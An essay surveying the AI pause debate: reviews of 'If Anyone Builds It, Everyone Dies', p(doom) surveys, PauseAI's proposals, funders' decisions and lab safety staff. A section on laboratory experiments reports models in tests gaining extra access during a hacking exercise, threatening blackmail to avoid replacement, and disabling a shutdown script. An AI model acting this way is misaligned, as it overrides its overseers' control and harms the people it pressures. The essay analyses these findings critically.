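Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument with how companies make AI. Engineers train a very large network until its behaviour scores well, but they don't write its goals and understand little of what they have made. An AI trained to paint a barn red might end up liking bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks, since each of these would get the barn painted. Nobody would notice the difference until the AI was clever enough to get what it liked in some other way. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected people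 for passing on their genes and ended up with people who use contraception. They argue that a superintelligence with such drives would find humans in its way, and that humans would have no realistic chance of stopping it. They therefore want a worldwide ban.

PauseAI's own wording varies. In a summary of one of its articles, PauseAI said that the likelihood of an AI takeover "becomes very high" as AI surpasses human capabilities. On a flyer, it admitted that there is "not complete consensus" and named the AI researcher Yann LeCun as a dissenter, but argued that ignoring the experts' warning would still be reckless.

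Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, reviewed the book in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He thought its first two parts were the best explanation of the basic case for a general audience and said he would happily recommend it, but he did not accept its thesis. He complained that Yudkowsky and Soares slide between two claims: that a superintelligence built with today's techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone, and that any superintelligence would. The second follows from the first only if nothing important changes before someone builds one. Shlegeris expects a lot to change, because researchers may spend years working with powerful but not yet superhuman AI, see it misbehave, and use it to help with alignment.

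One commenter replied that alignment research is now at the stage of alchemy, and that Shlegeris was hoping AI could take it from there to a successful first moon landing in about three years. The commenter found this only "moderately crazy" but thought that people who hear of the plan should be very worried. *The title is reasonable* instead defends the book by pointing out that its claim is narrow. For instance, a reader may expect some company to be careful enough to stop in time, but that is a reason to think nobody will build a superintelligence, not a reason to think people would survive one. This doesn't answer Shlegeris, who was already sympathetic to the narrow claim and objected to the wider one.

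Other reviewers found gaps in the narrow claim. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never fully explain some of their premises. Transformer's *Book Review* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares have no compelling explanation for why humans keep monkeys around even though eliminating them might serve human aims better. Jakub Kraus, in Lawfare, treated it as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

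An EA Forum reviewer put numbers on the doubts by multiplying five estimates:

- a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents
- a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them
- a 30% chance that better methods fail too
- a 40% chance that no near miss frightens people into stopping
- an 80% chance that the AI could then kill or disempower everyone

The product of the five estimates is 2.6%, but it would be 59% if each were 90%. The method is valid as long as each estimate assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed, but such estimates are hard to make. Someone who supposes that two attempts at alignment have failed should probably suspect that alignment is very difficult and raise the later estimates. Even so, the reviewer considered a 2.6% risk outrageous and wanted the world to do much more about it.

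The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, also criticised the book. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Rob Bensinger of MIRI interpreted him as more or less asking governments to let the AI race continue. MacAskill denied this, and Bensinger later said he had been overconfident about what MacAskill believed. MacAskill described a view in which the risk of AI takeover is high but not extreme, perhaps 1% to 40%, and the right response is to try everything that helps a little, including ways to slow AI down.

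Bensinger argued that nobody would put their family on a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. MacAskill replied that the book does not argue for a 10% risk. A 10% risk may be enough to justify a halt, but it doesn't follow that everything else is futile, and MacAskill feared that readers would conclude it was. He had recently tried to interest a potential donor in AI safety who was rich enough to double the field's philanthropic funding. The person took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI, thought this would never happen, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guessed that a TIME article by Yudkowsky was partly to blame.

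In a later exchange, Shlegeris told Bensinger that the claims that matter most for policy are much weaker than the one Yudkowsky and Soares emphasised. Bensinger accepted that critics could fairly attack the stronger claim, but wanted them to tell their readers how much they agreed with. He had a point about MacAskill, who had told his large audience on X that the risk was "enormously important" but not that he favoured keeping the option to slow AI down.

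### What p(doom) figures measure

On the book's website, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* opens with a 2022 survey in which 48% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts ran that survey and repeated it in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, almost four times as many as before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reported that the share had fallen to 38%. This newer figure was available well before the book came out. But the older one is not much of an exaggeration, because 41% to 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance when asked more directly about extinction.

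Nearly every respondent in 2023 answered the first question in this table and one of the other three, which the researchers assigned at random.

| Question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that human-level AI turns out "extremely bad" in the long run | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
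| Chance that human inability to control AI causes this | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Chance that AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

In the second row, the mean (16.2%) is far above the median (5%). Half of the respondents answered 5% or less, which contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean. The more worried half must have contributed at least the other 13.7 points, so their answers averaged at least 27%. A campaigner could truthfully write that AI researchers put the risk at about one in six on average, and an opponent could truthfully write that the typical researcher puts it at one in twenty.

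Question wording also affects the answers. The third row covers losing control of AI, which is only one of the ways AI could end humanity, so its figures should not be higher than those in the second row. They are higher on both measures, and sampling error would not easily explain the gap between the means. The last three questions also each cover permanent disempowerment, not just extinction.

A slogan about extinction also omits the same researchers' views on speed. When asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower, 38% chose faster and 27% chose the current speed. 68% thought a good long-run outcome was more likely than a bad one. Campaigners can cite the survey as evidence that many researchers take catastrophe seriously, but not as evidence that they want a pause.

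Some AI researchers distrusted the survey altogether. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they worried that it was biased towards alarm. AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders that promote EA, and Grace had argued for slowing AI. She answered the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Only 15% of the researchers she contacted took part, but the invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. This is good evidence that the result was not caused by worried researchers being more likely to take part. It doesn't show that the respondents are good forecasters, and Grace herself recommends treating their answers as rough estimates.

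Lists of individual estimates are harder to interpret, because the people on them are often predicting different things. Paul Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built, but a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in that time. In the comments on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction from a takeover, so a campaigner could quote Shlegeris's p(doom) as 35% or as 9%.

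The leaders in that survey gave a median estimate of 25%, but the mean was 34% because nine of the 59 gave 70% or more. One respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, though not necessarily bad.

PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* is fairly careful about this. It warns that people use different definitions and often don't specify a time span, gives the survey medians beside the mean, and marks one poll of engineers as possibly flawed. A note on the estimate by PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, explains that his 60% chance of avoiding doom consists largely of "we can pause". His figure is therefore partly a prediction about whether PauseAI will succeed. The book's website gives a related reason for disliking p(doom). Someone may give a high number because they think catastrophe is unavoidable, or because they think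 people could prevent it but won't, and listeners who assume the first may give up.

A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), separates some of these assumptions. Experts estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate for the period up to 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid enough that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. Activists could reasonably cite this difference as an argument for slowing down, though the estimates are for a catastrophe that most of humanity might survive.

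### What the laboratory experiments tested

Yudkowsky and Soares also draw on tests of real models. In 2024 OpenAI tested its o1 model's hacking ability with exercises that required breaking into a machine and reading a hidden piece of text. In one exercise the target machine failed to start. The model scanned the network, found that the testers had accidentally left open the software that controlled their machines, and used it to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the hidden text. OpenAI regarded this as harmless troubleshooting, but also as an example of a model gaining extra access to reach a goal.

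Yudkowsky and Soares use the episode to argue that training an AI to succeed produces one that acts as if it wants to succeed. cipher, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*, had many complaints about the book but noted that Yudkowsky and Soares do tell readers that the testers had prompted the model to hack, which is the most important condition of the test. The test is good evidence that a model can be persistent and inventive at a task people give it, but weak evidence that it would deceive them for its own purposes.

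An experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025 comes closer to self-preservation. The researchers gave models access to a fictional company's email, where a model could read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several companies often threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had deliberately left them few other ways to avoid replacement, and knew of no such case in real use. Citing the blackmail without those conditions makes it sound like something models do of their own accord.

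Critics of the campaigners can also lose track of the experimental conditions. The EA Forum reviewer who arrived at 2.6% dismissed Anthropic's blackmail result on the grounds that Google DeepMind had traced it to confusion about instructions. DeepMind's researchers had examined a different experiment, by Palisade Research, in which models sometimes disabled a shutdown script and went on solving maths problems. The models complied when the DeepMind researchers made it clear that shutdown took priority. This is a good reason to doubt that a survival drive explains Palisade's result, but it does not apply to Anthropic's.

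### Limits that harmless models have passed

PauseAI's proposed treaty would create an international agency to approve new training runs above a certain size, "e.g. 1 billion parameters" (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A stricter rule would forbid training any general model with more than a trillion parameters, more than 10^25 computing operations in training, or an expected score above 86% on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects), unless the developer could guarantee the model's safety.

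In the March 2025 LessWrong discussion of PauseAI, one respondent called these demands very steep. The respondent claimed to have the means to train a one-billion-parameter model personally, and said many models had already passed 86% on MMLU without doing any harm. People who wanted a pause, the respondent suggested, might therefore prefer to back a more lenient proposal that governments might adopt. The student who had started the discussion replied that the website was probably out of date and that PauseAI meant to keep AI at its current level. However, a March 2026 copy of PauseAI's site still contained both figures.

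One figure is worse than the other. One billion parameters was only an example of the size at which models might start to need official approval, and it is a thousandth of the size at which the ban would apply. Some critics made a similar mistake about Yudkowsky and Soares, who suggested international monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, by reading this as a ban on owning them.

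The MMLU figure is harder to defend, because it would trigger the ban by itself. In the 9 October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) referred instead to capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the test, so PauseAI probably meant 86% to represent the same level. Much smaller models later reached that score. Under the rule as written, they would need a guarantee of safety, although PauseAI promises in *Mitigating pause failures* to ban "only the largest, general models".

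A limit based only on model size would have the opposite fault. Tan, commenting on the EA Forum, objected that PauseAI seemed to assume that stopping companies from training bigger models would stop progress, when more and more of the gains came from letting models compute for longer as they answer. A capability test can detect those gains, so PauseAI has a reason to replace the MMLU figure with a better test rather than just delete it.

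It is unclear how much an outdated number on a website harms a protest group. Another LessWrong respondent, who had read the research on protests, doubted that such minor flaws would make protests backfire. The critic answered that people might still refuse to be associated with claims they considered careless, either on principle or from instinctive distaste. That seems likely among people who work on AI for a living.

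### Quoting the companies' own researchers

By September 2026, campaigners could quote AI company staff instead of surveys. On its page for the October walkout, Irreplaceable quoted five current or recently departed Anthropic and OpenAI employees, with dates and links. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that AI might kill everyone and "we need to slow down". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) confirms the Hubinger quotation and reports his view that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

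This is more accurate than much of what came before. Readers can check each quotation, and Irreplaceable's summary, that the people building AI say it "could kill us all", is a weaker claim than the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But some of the quotations support that summary better than others. Dario Amodei's is about slowing the pace of improvement and doesn't mention death. Sam Altman begins his by saying there are two ways AI could go very badly, but Irreplaceable cut the quotation off after the first, which is losing control to AI.

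Irreplaceable also quotes people chosen for their alarm, so their views are a poor guide to expert opinion in general. Hubinger's estimate is far higher than the median estimate from experts the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a few months earlier. Even assuming rapid progress, that median was a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and the survey counted the death of a tenth of humanity as a catastrophe.

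Readers can also take an accurate quotation to mean something different from what the speaker meant. Axios reported that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while outsiders hear a safety alarm that would ground an aircraft. The book's website argues that the outsiders are right, because even a 5% chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting down the whole field. It adds that people who trade p(doom) figures at parties have lost sight of what the numbers mean.

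## What funders decided

A grant is a stronger sign of belief than a poll answer, because it leaves the funder with less to give other groups. A refusal to fund a protest group is harder to interpret, since funders seldom say whether they oppose a pause, like the idea but doubt the group, or just prefer other applications.

### Open Philanthropy's refusal

Elmore says Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) told her in 2023 that it would not explore a pause as a policy or as a cause for advocacy. She called its reasons nonsensical but did not say what they were.

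Elmore's explanation of the refusal has become harsher over time. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, a 2024 appeal to EA Forum users, she wrote that the funder "will not fund us for political reasons". When she set out her plans for 2026, she wrote that its staff had lied to her and that she now knew they had done so to serve Anthropic's interests, but she did not say how she knew.

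Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team came closest to replying in late 2024, posting on the forum as lukeprog. He was answering general complaints and did not mention PauseAI. He wrote that people cannot tell from a refusal why his team made it, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Often, he said, his team thought a project was good but better suited to another funder, or the team had other priorities that quarter.

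Muehlhauser also described a general policy that would count against a pause campaign. Open Philanthropy was very unsure how large the risk from AI was and what would reduce it, so most of its AI money had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, "rather than work that advocates for specific interventions". A treaty to halt AI is a very specific intervention. In a separate post giving his personal view, Muehlhauser credited most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and the network of government AI safety institutes, to dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. He thought public argument might be necessary but was only a small part of the work. Someone with these views could decline to fund PauseAI US for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.

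### The alleged conflict of interest

Elmore's suspicion has some basis. Open Philanthropy's largest funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz had money in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who was still at Open Philanthropy in 2023, is married to Anthropic's president. When he left in 2024, he said the organisation would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially given his marriage. A forum user guessed that he might be among the ten people who stood to lose the most money from a pause.

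But Karnofsky had also explained publicly why he feared that campaigning for a pause would produce a weak, partial one. That argument alone could explain the refusal. People with friends and money at an AI company may also find such arguments easier to accept. A reader of Elmore's November 2024 fundraising thread compared this to journalists who drop stories without being told to because they can guess what their bosses want. No public evidence distinguishes between these two explanations, and the second doesn't require anyone to have lied.

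Muehlhauser said that AI companies were creating enormous risks, that their safety precautions were inadequate, and that people in the field criticised them too rarely. He later posted examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising the companies. A reader questioned whether writers at Vox's Future Perfect belonged on the list, and Muehlhauser agreed that they did not. The remaining examples are good evidence that a grantee could criticise AI companies, but campaigning to stop a company's main work goes much further than criticising it.

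Oliver Habryka of LessWrong thought Open Philanthropy no longer minded criticism of OpenAI, because it had already lost its good relations with the company, but that criticising Anthropic was slightly risky for a grantee, particularly one who said the company should stop. He warned that he was speculating. He thought the main problem was that Open Philanthropy avoided anyone who might embarrass Moskovitz by saying something strange or controversial in public. A funder that cautious would avoid a protest group even if the funder had no connection to any AI company.

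Another commenter in the same discussion reported seeing Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risk to policymakers. The commenter expected the funder to defend this by saying the messengers were too inexperienced and might do harm. They thought Open Philanthropy had usually judged this trade-off badly, but accepted that the trade-off was real because few people knew both AI and policy well.

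Elmore's tone is a less convincing explanation for the 2023 refusal. Many people have complained about it, including some who support grassroots campaigning. After she accused one critic of threatening to stop caring about AI risk, another commenter pointed out that the critic had worked with a member of her staff on a project arguing for grassroots lobbying of Congress. But these complaints are mostly about what she wrote after the refusal, partly in anger at it. They may help explain why some donors stay away now.

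Jaan Tallinn's funding is the strongest evidence against a purely financial explanation. He invested early in DeepMind and also invested in Anthropic, and has described his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an overview of grantmakers, lists efforts to restrict AI among his priorities, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which he finances, has given money to PauseAI US. So a stake in Anthropic does not prevent a donor from funding people who want to halt its work, though it could still influence how much the donor gives.

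### Who did give

Elmore started with a grant from the Lightspeed programme and gifts from individual donors. The gifts ranged from about $400 to $10,000 and allowed her to leave her job. SFF then gave PauseAI US several "speculation grants", which it makes before its main funding round, but gave it nothing in the main round of 2024. That left PauseAI US with only enough money to last until the end of the year.

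A reader of the fundraising thread asked what SFF had said, because one funder's refusal might be evidence that others should refuse too. Elmore had not yet received any feedback. Some readers suspected that Tallinn's investments had influenced the decision, but another replied that Tallinn generally doesn't vote on the fund's grants. SFF had supported the group earlier that year, and Elmore later said it was one of the group's funders, so one round without a grant does not establish the fund's view of protest.

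PauseAI US (2024) asked the public for $150,000 to cover the first half of 2025 and raised $100,000. Most of that seems to have come from Greg Colbourn, who gave a bitcoin worth about $90,000. He thought humanity was unlikely to survive the next five to ten years without a global moratorium, and was disappointed that the big funders still concentrated on alignment research. He had also tried to bring together donors able to give at least $100,000 each, in *Funding circle aimed at slowing down AI*. Elmore gave back a considerable part of her salary.

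Michael Dickens reached a similar conclusion more cautiously. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), Dickens wrote that alignment research might well fail to solve the problem before superintelligent AI arrived. This made policy work look more promising, and advocacy for a pause or slowdown look most promising. Dickens had trouble choosing between the global PauseAI organisation and PauseAI US. Elmore recommended PauseAI US, her own organisation, and admitted her bias. She said that it had three full-time employees at the time while the global organisation had none, and that most of the AI companies were in the United States.

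Another donor, Jason, thought campaigns for a pause were short of money partly because of funders' ideology. PauseAI was willing to talk about mass unemployment, which the public understands more easily than extinction but some funders like less. He thought talking about unemployment would eventually be critical to changing public opinion.

### The 2024 donation election

Jason had increased his gift after seeing PauseAI US do well in the EA Forum's donation election, in which forum users voted on how to divide a shared fund among charities. Each voter ranked as many charities as they liked. The organisers repeatedly eliminated the charity with the fewest first-place votes and transferred each of its ballots to that voter's next choice, until three charities remained. According to *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024), 485 people voted, and the six leading charities did as follows:

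| Charity | Voters who ranked it | First places | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 260 | 36 | $7,844 |
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | 251 | 60 | $8,271 |
| Rethink Priorities | 249 | 32 | $9,484 |
| Wild Animal Initiative | 192 | 24 | None |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 187 | 44 | None |
| PauseAI US | 166 | 43 | None |

PauseAI US received more first-place votes than two of the three winners. It lost because only about a third of voters ranked it at all, so it gained too few votes as other charities were eliminated. That is a respectable result for a young protest group competing with well-known charities. It is also weak evidence of opposition, since a voter who ranked a shrimp charity first may just care most about animals.

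Some voters opposed PauseAI US, though. Of the 44 people who ranked every charity, ten put it last, twice as many as for any other charity. The forum user who counted these votes guessed that most of the pattern was noise, but thought it was some evidence that PauseAI US was unusually polarising. With nearly forty charities on the ballot, an even spread would have given each about one last place, and ten is too many to be luck. The 44 were only 9% of voters, and probably unusually committed ones. Still, PauseAI US evidently had enthusiastic supporters as well as people who thought it worse than every alternative, perhaps even harmful.

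PauseAI US lost little by missing the $8,000 prize, which would have covered about ten days of its expected spending of slightly under $300,000 a year. Elmore had spent many hours answering what she called very demanding questions, and some people who read her answers donated separately. She did not enter the next year's election, mainly for family reasons, but she also said she no longer thought persuading EAs was worth her time. In her view, younger and less involved forum users like the idea of a pause, while the hostility comes from the core community in the San Francisco Bay Area. If she is right, the people who vote in donation elections are easier to persuade than the people who control large grants.

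### The case for paying for a movement

Elmore projected a budget of about $440,000 for 2026, similar to the year before, but wanted to raise $1 million so that PauseAI US could build a reserve and add to its three employees. She denied that the organisation was struggling. She said it had many funders, including the Future of Life Institute and SFF, and thought this made it healthier than EA charities that depend on one or two. Its budget is still small for the field. The Future of Life Institute's $17 million in 2024 was about forty times as large, although the institute does much besides campaigning. Fournes said that ControlAI, whose work is closer to PauseAI's, had about ten times the budget of the global PauseAI organisation.

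The global PauseAI made its own appeal in June 2026, in which its leaders argued that AI safety already has experts to sound the alarm and policy groups to draft laws, but almost nobody organising voters. They said a politician convinced by a briefing may still do nothing, because the industry is lobbying against action and no constituent has written in. In their view, letters from voters don't need to be well argued, since their number shows how many people care enough to remember the subject at an election. They also argued that a crisis may make a treaty possible only briefly, so someone has to build the movement beforehand.

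They said $300,000 a year would keep the organisation running. About $1 million would pay for a policy director, a fundraiser and new chapters in Asia, and $3.5 million would pay for advertising and lobbyists in several countries. Fournes was at least 80% confident that ten times the money could produce a large and effective movement within two years.

A reader objected that the US government had just imposed a one-off ban involving Anthropic's Fable model without any mass movement behind it. Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without public pressure. He argued that a lasting international pause is different because it goes against both a powerful industry and governments' wish to stay ahead, and that a president can quickly undo a predecessor's sudden decision. His answer is reasonable, but it makes the case for a mass movement harder to test, since a movement could be vital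 to a treaty and still show no results for years.

### Requests for results

Donors kept asking what their money had achieved. A prospective donor was happy with PauseAI US's protests but asked why its lobbying would add anything to what other groups did. Felix De Simone, who ran the lobbying, replied that he had spoken to 16 congressional offices since August 2024 and planned to speak to more than 50 others within six months. He said many of them had not heard of AI escaping human control before. The global PauseAI organization got its first figures on participation only in 2026, from a tool that helps people email their representatives.

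These figures record what people did, but not whether any politician changed position as a result. One forum user wanted Elmore to make a bet, judged by an outsider, on whether PauseAI could point within five years to a conspicuous success or to a reduction in existential risk of half a basis point (one in 20,000). She thought such a bet would waste time and confuse matters, because hardly any clear prediction would settle whether the group was worth funding. She was surely right about the second part of the bet, because nobody can measure such a small change in existential risk.

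Elmore has also accused EAs of using demands for rigour to avoid thinking about a pause. She complained that they stayed away from her protests and then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss the policy. But a forum user fairly asked her what the group had won, what those wins had cost, and why she was confident if there were no numbers. Donors could ask the same of the programmes that Open Philanthropy prefers. The number of researchers a fellowship has trained is easier to count than the number of minds a march has changed, but it is no better a measure of whether the world is safer.

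### Funding in 2026

It is unclear whether the largest funder has changed its mind. Its November 2025 newsletter highlighted its leaders' explanation of why it funds work to harness AI's benefits as well as work to reduce the risks (Open Philanthropy, 2025). A funder with both aims will see delay as a drawback, even if it sometimes thinks delay is justified. The leaders surveyed in February 2026 wanted more resources for advocacy, but that June the global PauseAI announced that its money would run out in October. Fournes later reported a donation that would fund it for another two months, and said PauseAI would go back to relying on volunteers if the money ran out.

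The conflict of interest Elmore alleges could also grow. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, and share sales are turning some of that wealth into cash. Coefficient Giving is among the organisations well placed to advise on how to spend it. One EA Forum writer worried that an AI company's employees could become the main funders of the groups meant to oversee it.

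## Activists and safety staff inside the AI companies

Many safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took their jobs because they fear advanced AI, and they often come from the same circles as the activists protesting outside. Elmore no longer counts them as allies. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she said in a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. Other EAs seem less strict, since most voters in Denkenberger's poll accepted working at an AI lab in some capacity.

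### The case for staying and the case for leaving

Joe Carlsmith set out both cases in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy after about seven years to help Anthropic write the "constitution" that describes how its model Claude should behave. Carlsmith is a philosopher who has written long reports on whether AI might seek power. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) argued that AI companies are unusually well placed to run safety experiments on the most advanced models and share the results, set standards for the industry, and support regulation or a pause with the credibility of people who build the technology. He also thought that someone has to work out how to make AI safe, because most proposed pauses would buy time for that work.

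Employees can also put pressure on their employer. A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* believed that safety-conscious staff and Amazon had been the two main influences on Anthropic's position on SB-1047. Elmore told Shapira that Anthropic sometimes seems to act to reassure its employees, for example by saying it would be good to have the option to pause. But she thinks these gestures mainly relieve the tension so that people feel able to stay.

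The case for leaving starts from the fact that the companies mostly build more powerful models. In a footnote, Carlsmith conceded that a new employee should expect, to a first approximation, to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. If that is harmful, the employee needs a good reason to think their own work is an exception. Software engineers often ask one EA Forum writer whether they should work at a frontier lab, and the writer always says no, because no lab is on track to solve the hard parts of alignment. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic* adds that even well-meaning developers might lock in their own values.

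Employees may also have little power over the most important decisions. Carlsmith thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if its competitors did not, and wished he were more confident that it would. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher and activist, asked in the comments whether investors would then replace Dario Amodei. He noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled three of the five board seats as of November 2024, so investors could not replace Amodei alone. But a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust first.

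Another reader quoted Holden Karnofsky, speaking for himself, on when he would stop if he ran an AI company. Karnofsky would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its intentions were unclear, he would ask whether stopping would persuade governments and rivals to act or just make them laugh. On that view, how much insiders can achieve by stopping depends partly on how seriously outsiders already take the danger, and activists are trying to get outsiders to take it more seriously.

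Failed dissent over other issues is also discouraging. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes how an employee challenged Google's sale of cloud services to agencies in the Department of Homeland Security after federal officers had killed at least two people. The employee could say "I defied" but could not say it had worked. That dispute had nothing to do with existential risk, and one failure doesn't show that dissent never works.

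I find no contradiction between the two cases once they are applied to different tasks.

Employees can clearly do research on current models, but almost none of them can halt their company. Carlsmith himself was wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business, as a halt would.

### The reaction to Carlsmith's move

Carlsmith put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that Anthropic might play an important part in it. He believed that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to try. He thought the only good justification for trying was that someone else would do it anyway. He also gave some weight to the objection that his new job might not matter much, because most of the danger comes from AIs that ignore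 their instructions, however well people write them.

Elmore replied "Sellout" on X and also called the post "grade A cope". She later told Shapira that Carlsmith had listed every reason not to take the job and then taken it, and that she couldn't stand to see people congratulate him. She thought that hiring someone so well liked had made other Anthropic employees feel better about being there. She also guessed that he had found the work too exciting to turn down.

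Greg Colbourn made the same complaint at greater length under the EA Forum copy of Carlsmith's post. He thought the post read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith knew "deep down" that the job was unconscionable. Richard Y Chappell answered that Carlsmith probably just disagreed with Colbourn about which arguments were stronger. Colbourn argued more persuasively that a philosopher with Carlsmith's reputation might do more good by lobbying for a treaty that would restrain Anthropic along with everyone else, an option he said Carlsmith had overlooked. Carlsmith had said he was unsure whether he could do better work elsewhere, but chose not to explain his thinking.

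Colbourn's comment had 16 disagree votes and three agree votes when he checked. Carlsmith's post also drew more disagreement than agreement, with six votes to three. The commenter Michael_PJ pointed out that readers could consistently reject both, because Colbourn had accused Carlsmith of rationalising an immoral decision as well as making a mistake. Another commenter, calebp, thought many people with an offer from Anthropic could do something more ambitious, but felt good about this move because Carlsmith seemed so thoughtful and altruistic.

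Someone else asked Carlsmith why he had not signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that development will be safe. Several Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees had signed it. Carlsmith replied that he supported the right kind of global ban but was unsure what sort of public support it should require, and that he might still sign.

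Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to speak before joining Anthropic. He would need the company's approval only for what he wrote about his work there, and could otherwise write what he liked if he made clear that he spoke for himself. He said he would see it as a strong reason to leave if this arrangement failed. While working at the company, he has written at least one detailed essay on restraint, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

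### Pay and status

A reader asked Carlsmith why he was willing to own shares in Anthropic when he would be helping to shape Claude's character, since he could lose a lot of money by concluding that the model was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He planned to take the shares anyway, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom, security and family, but said he might give them up later. He also pointed out that if only safety staff refused shares, capabilities jobs would pay much more, and researchers who cared about both safety and money might choose those instead.

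An Anthropic employee in the same discussion was confident that owning shares had almost no effect on their decisions, and thought that friends at work, a stable high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know were much stronger influences. A reader replied that people often don't notice what influences them. Even if the employee was right, people worried about capture would still have reason for concern, because giving up shares would leave those other influences in place.

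Anthropic evidently worries about motives too. According to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026), its culture interview for job candidates includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. A source told Axios that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. The interview may deter some people who mainly want money, but it can't show how years of high pay will affect those who join.

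Shapira suggested that people should set conditions before joining. If he joined Anthropic, he would at least want to pin a message to his profile saying that he worked there but that somebody should stop the company. He thought that sought-after recruits could bargain like a union if many of them made such demands together. Carlsmith had already published something close to Shapira's message, though Shapira also wanted the company to send it. Elmore doubted that conditions would hold. She said that Evan Hubinger had helped write Anthropic's first RSP and argued for conditional commitments, but had stayed after the company dropped them.

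### Job listings on EA careers sites

Activists also blame the organisations that steer people towards jobs at the companies. One commenter on Elmore's fundraising post for 2026 called it "utterly immoral" that 80,000 Hours still listed dozens of safety jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI. The commenter thought these jobs let EAs earn high salaries and feel virtuous while helping reckless companies look responsible. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* criticises 80,000 Hours for continuing to recommend Anthropic to talented engineers after the company had turned to selling its models to Amazon and the military.

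It matters which jobs a site recommends, because the case for safety research does little to justify an engineering job that might consist of making models more powerful. For safety jobs, the site could use Carlsmith's argument that a person can do good work even at a harmful company. But Carlsmith needed a very long post to explain how little of Anthropic's conduct he was endorsing, and a job listing is too short to include such an explanation.

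Carlsmith also took seriously the worry that Anthropic was already absorbing too much of the field's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company. He decided to join anyway. A careers site that advises thousands of people could add far more to this concentration of talent than one philosopher does.

### How staff answered the hunger strikers

In September 2025, activists on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind appealed directly to the people working there. Guido Reichstadter, one of StopAI's founders, told The San Francisco Standard that he hoped to find "10 people of integrity at Anthropic" (*Hunger strikers in SF and London*, 2025). Two weeks into his strike, Anthropic had not publicly responded. The LessWrong commenter who credited staff with influence over SB-1047 had predicted that a striker at the entrance would cause more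 internal debate at Anthropic than at a company less concerned with safety, but any such debate stayed private.

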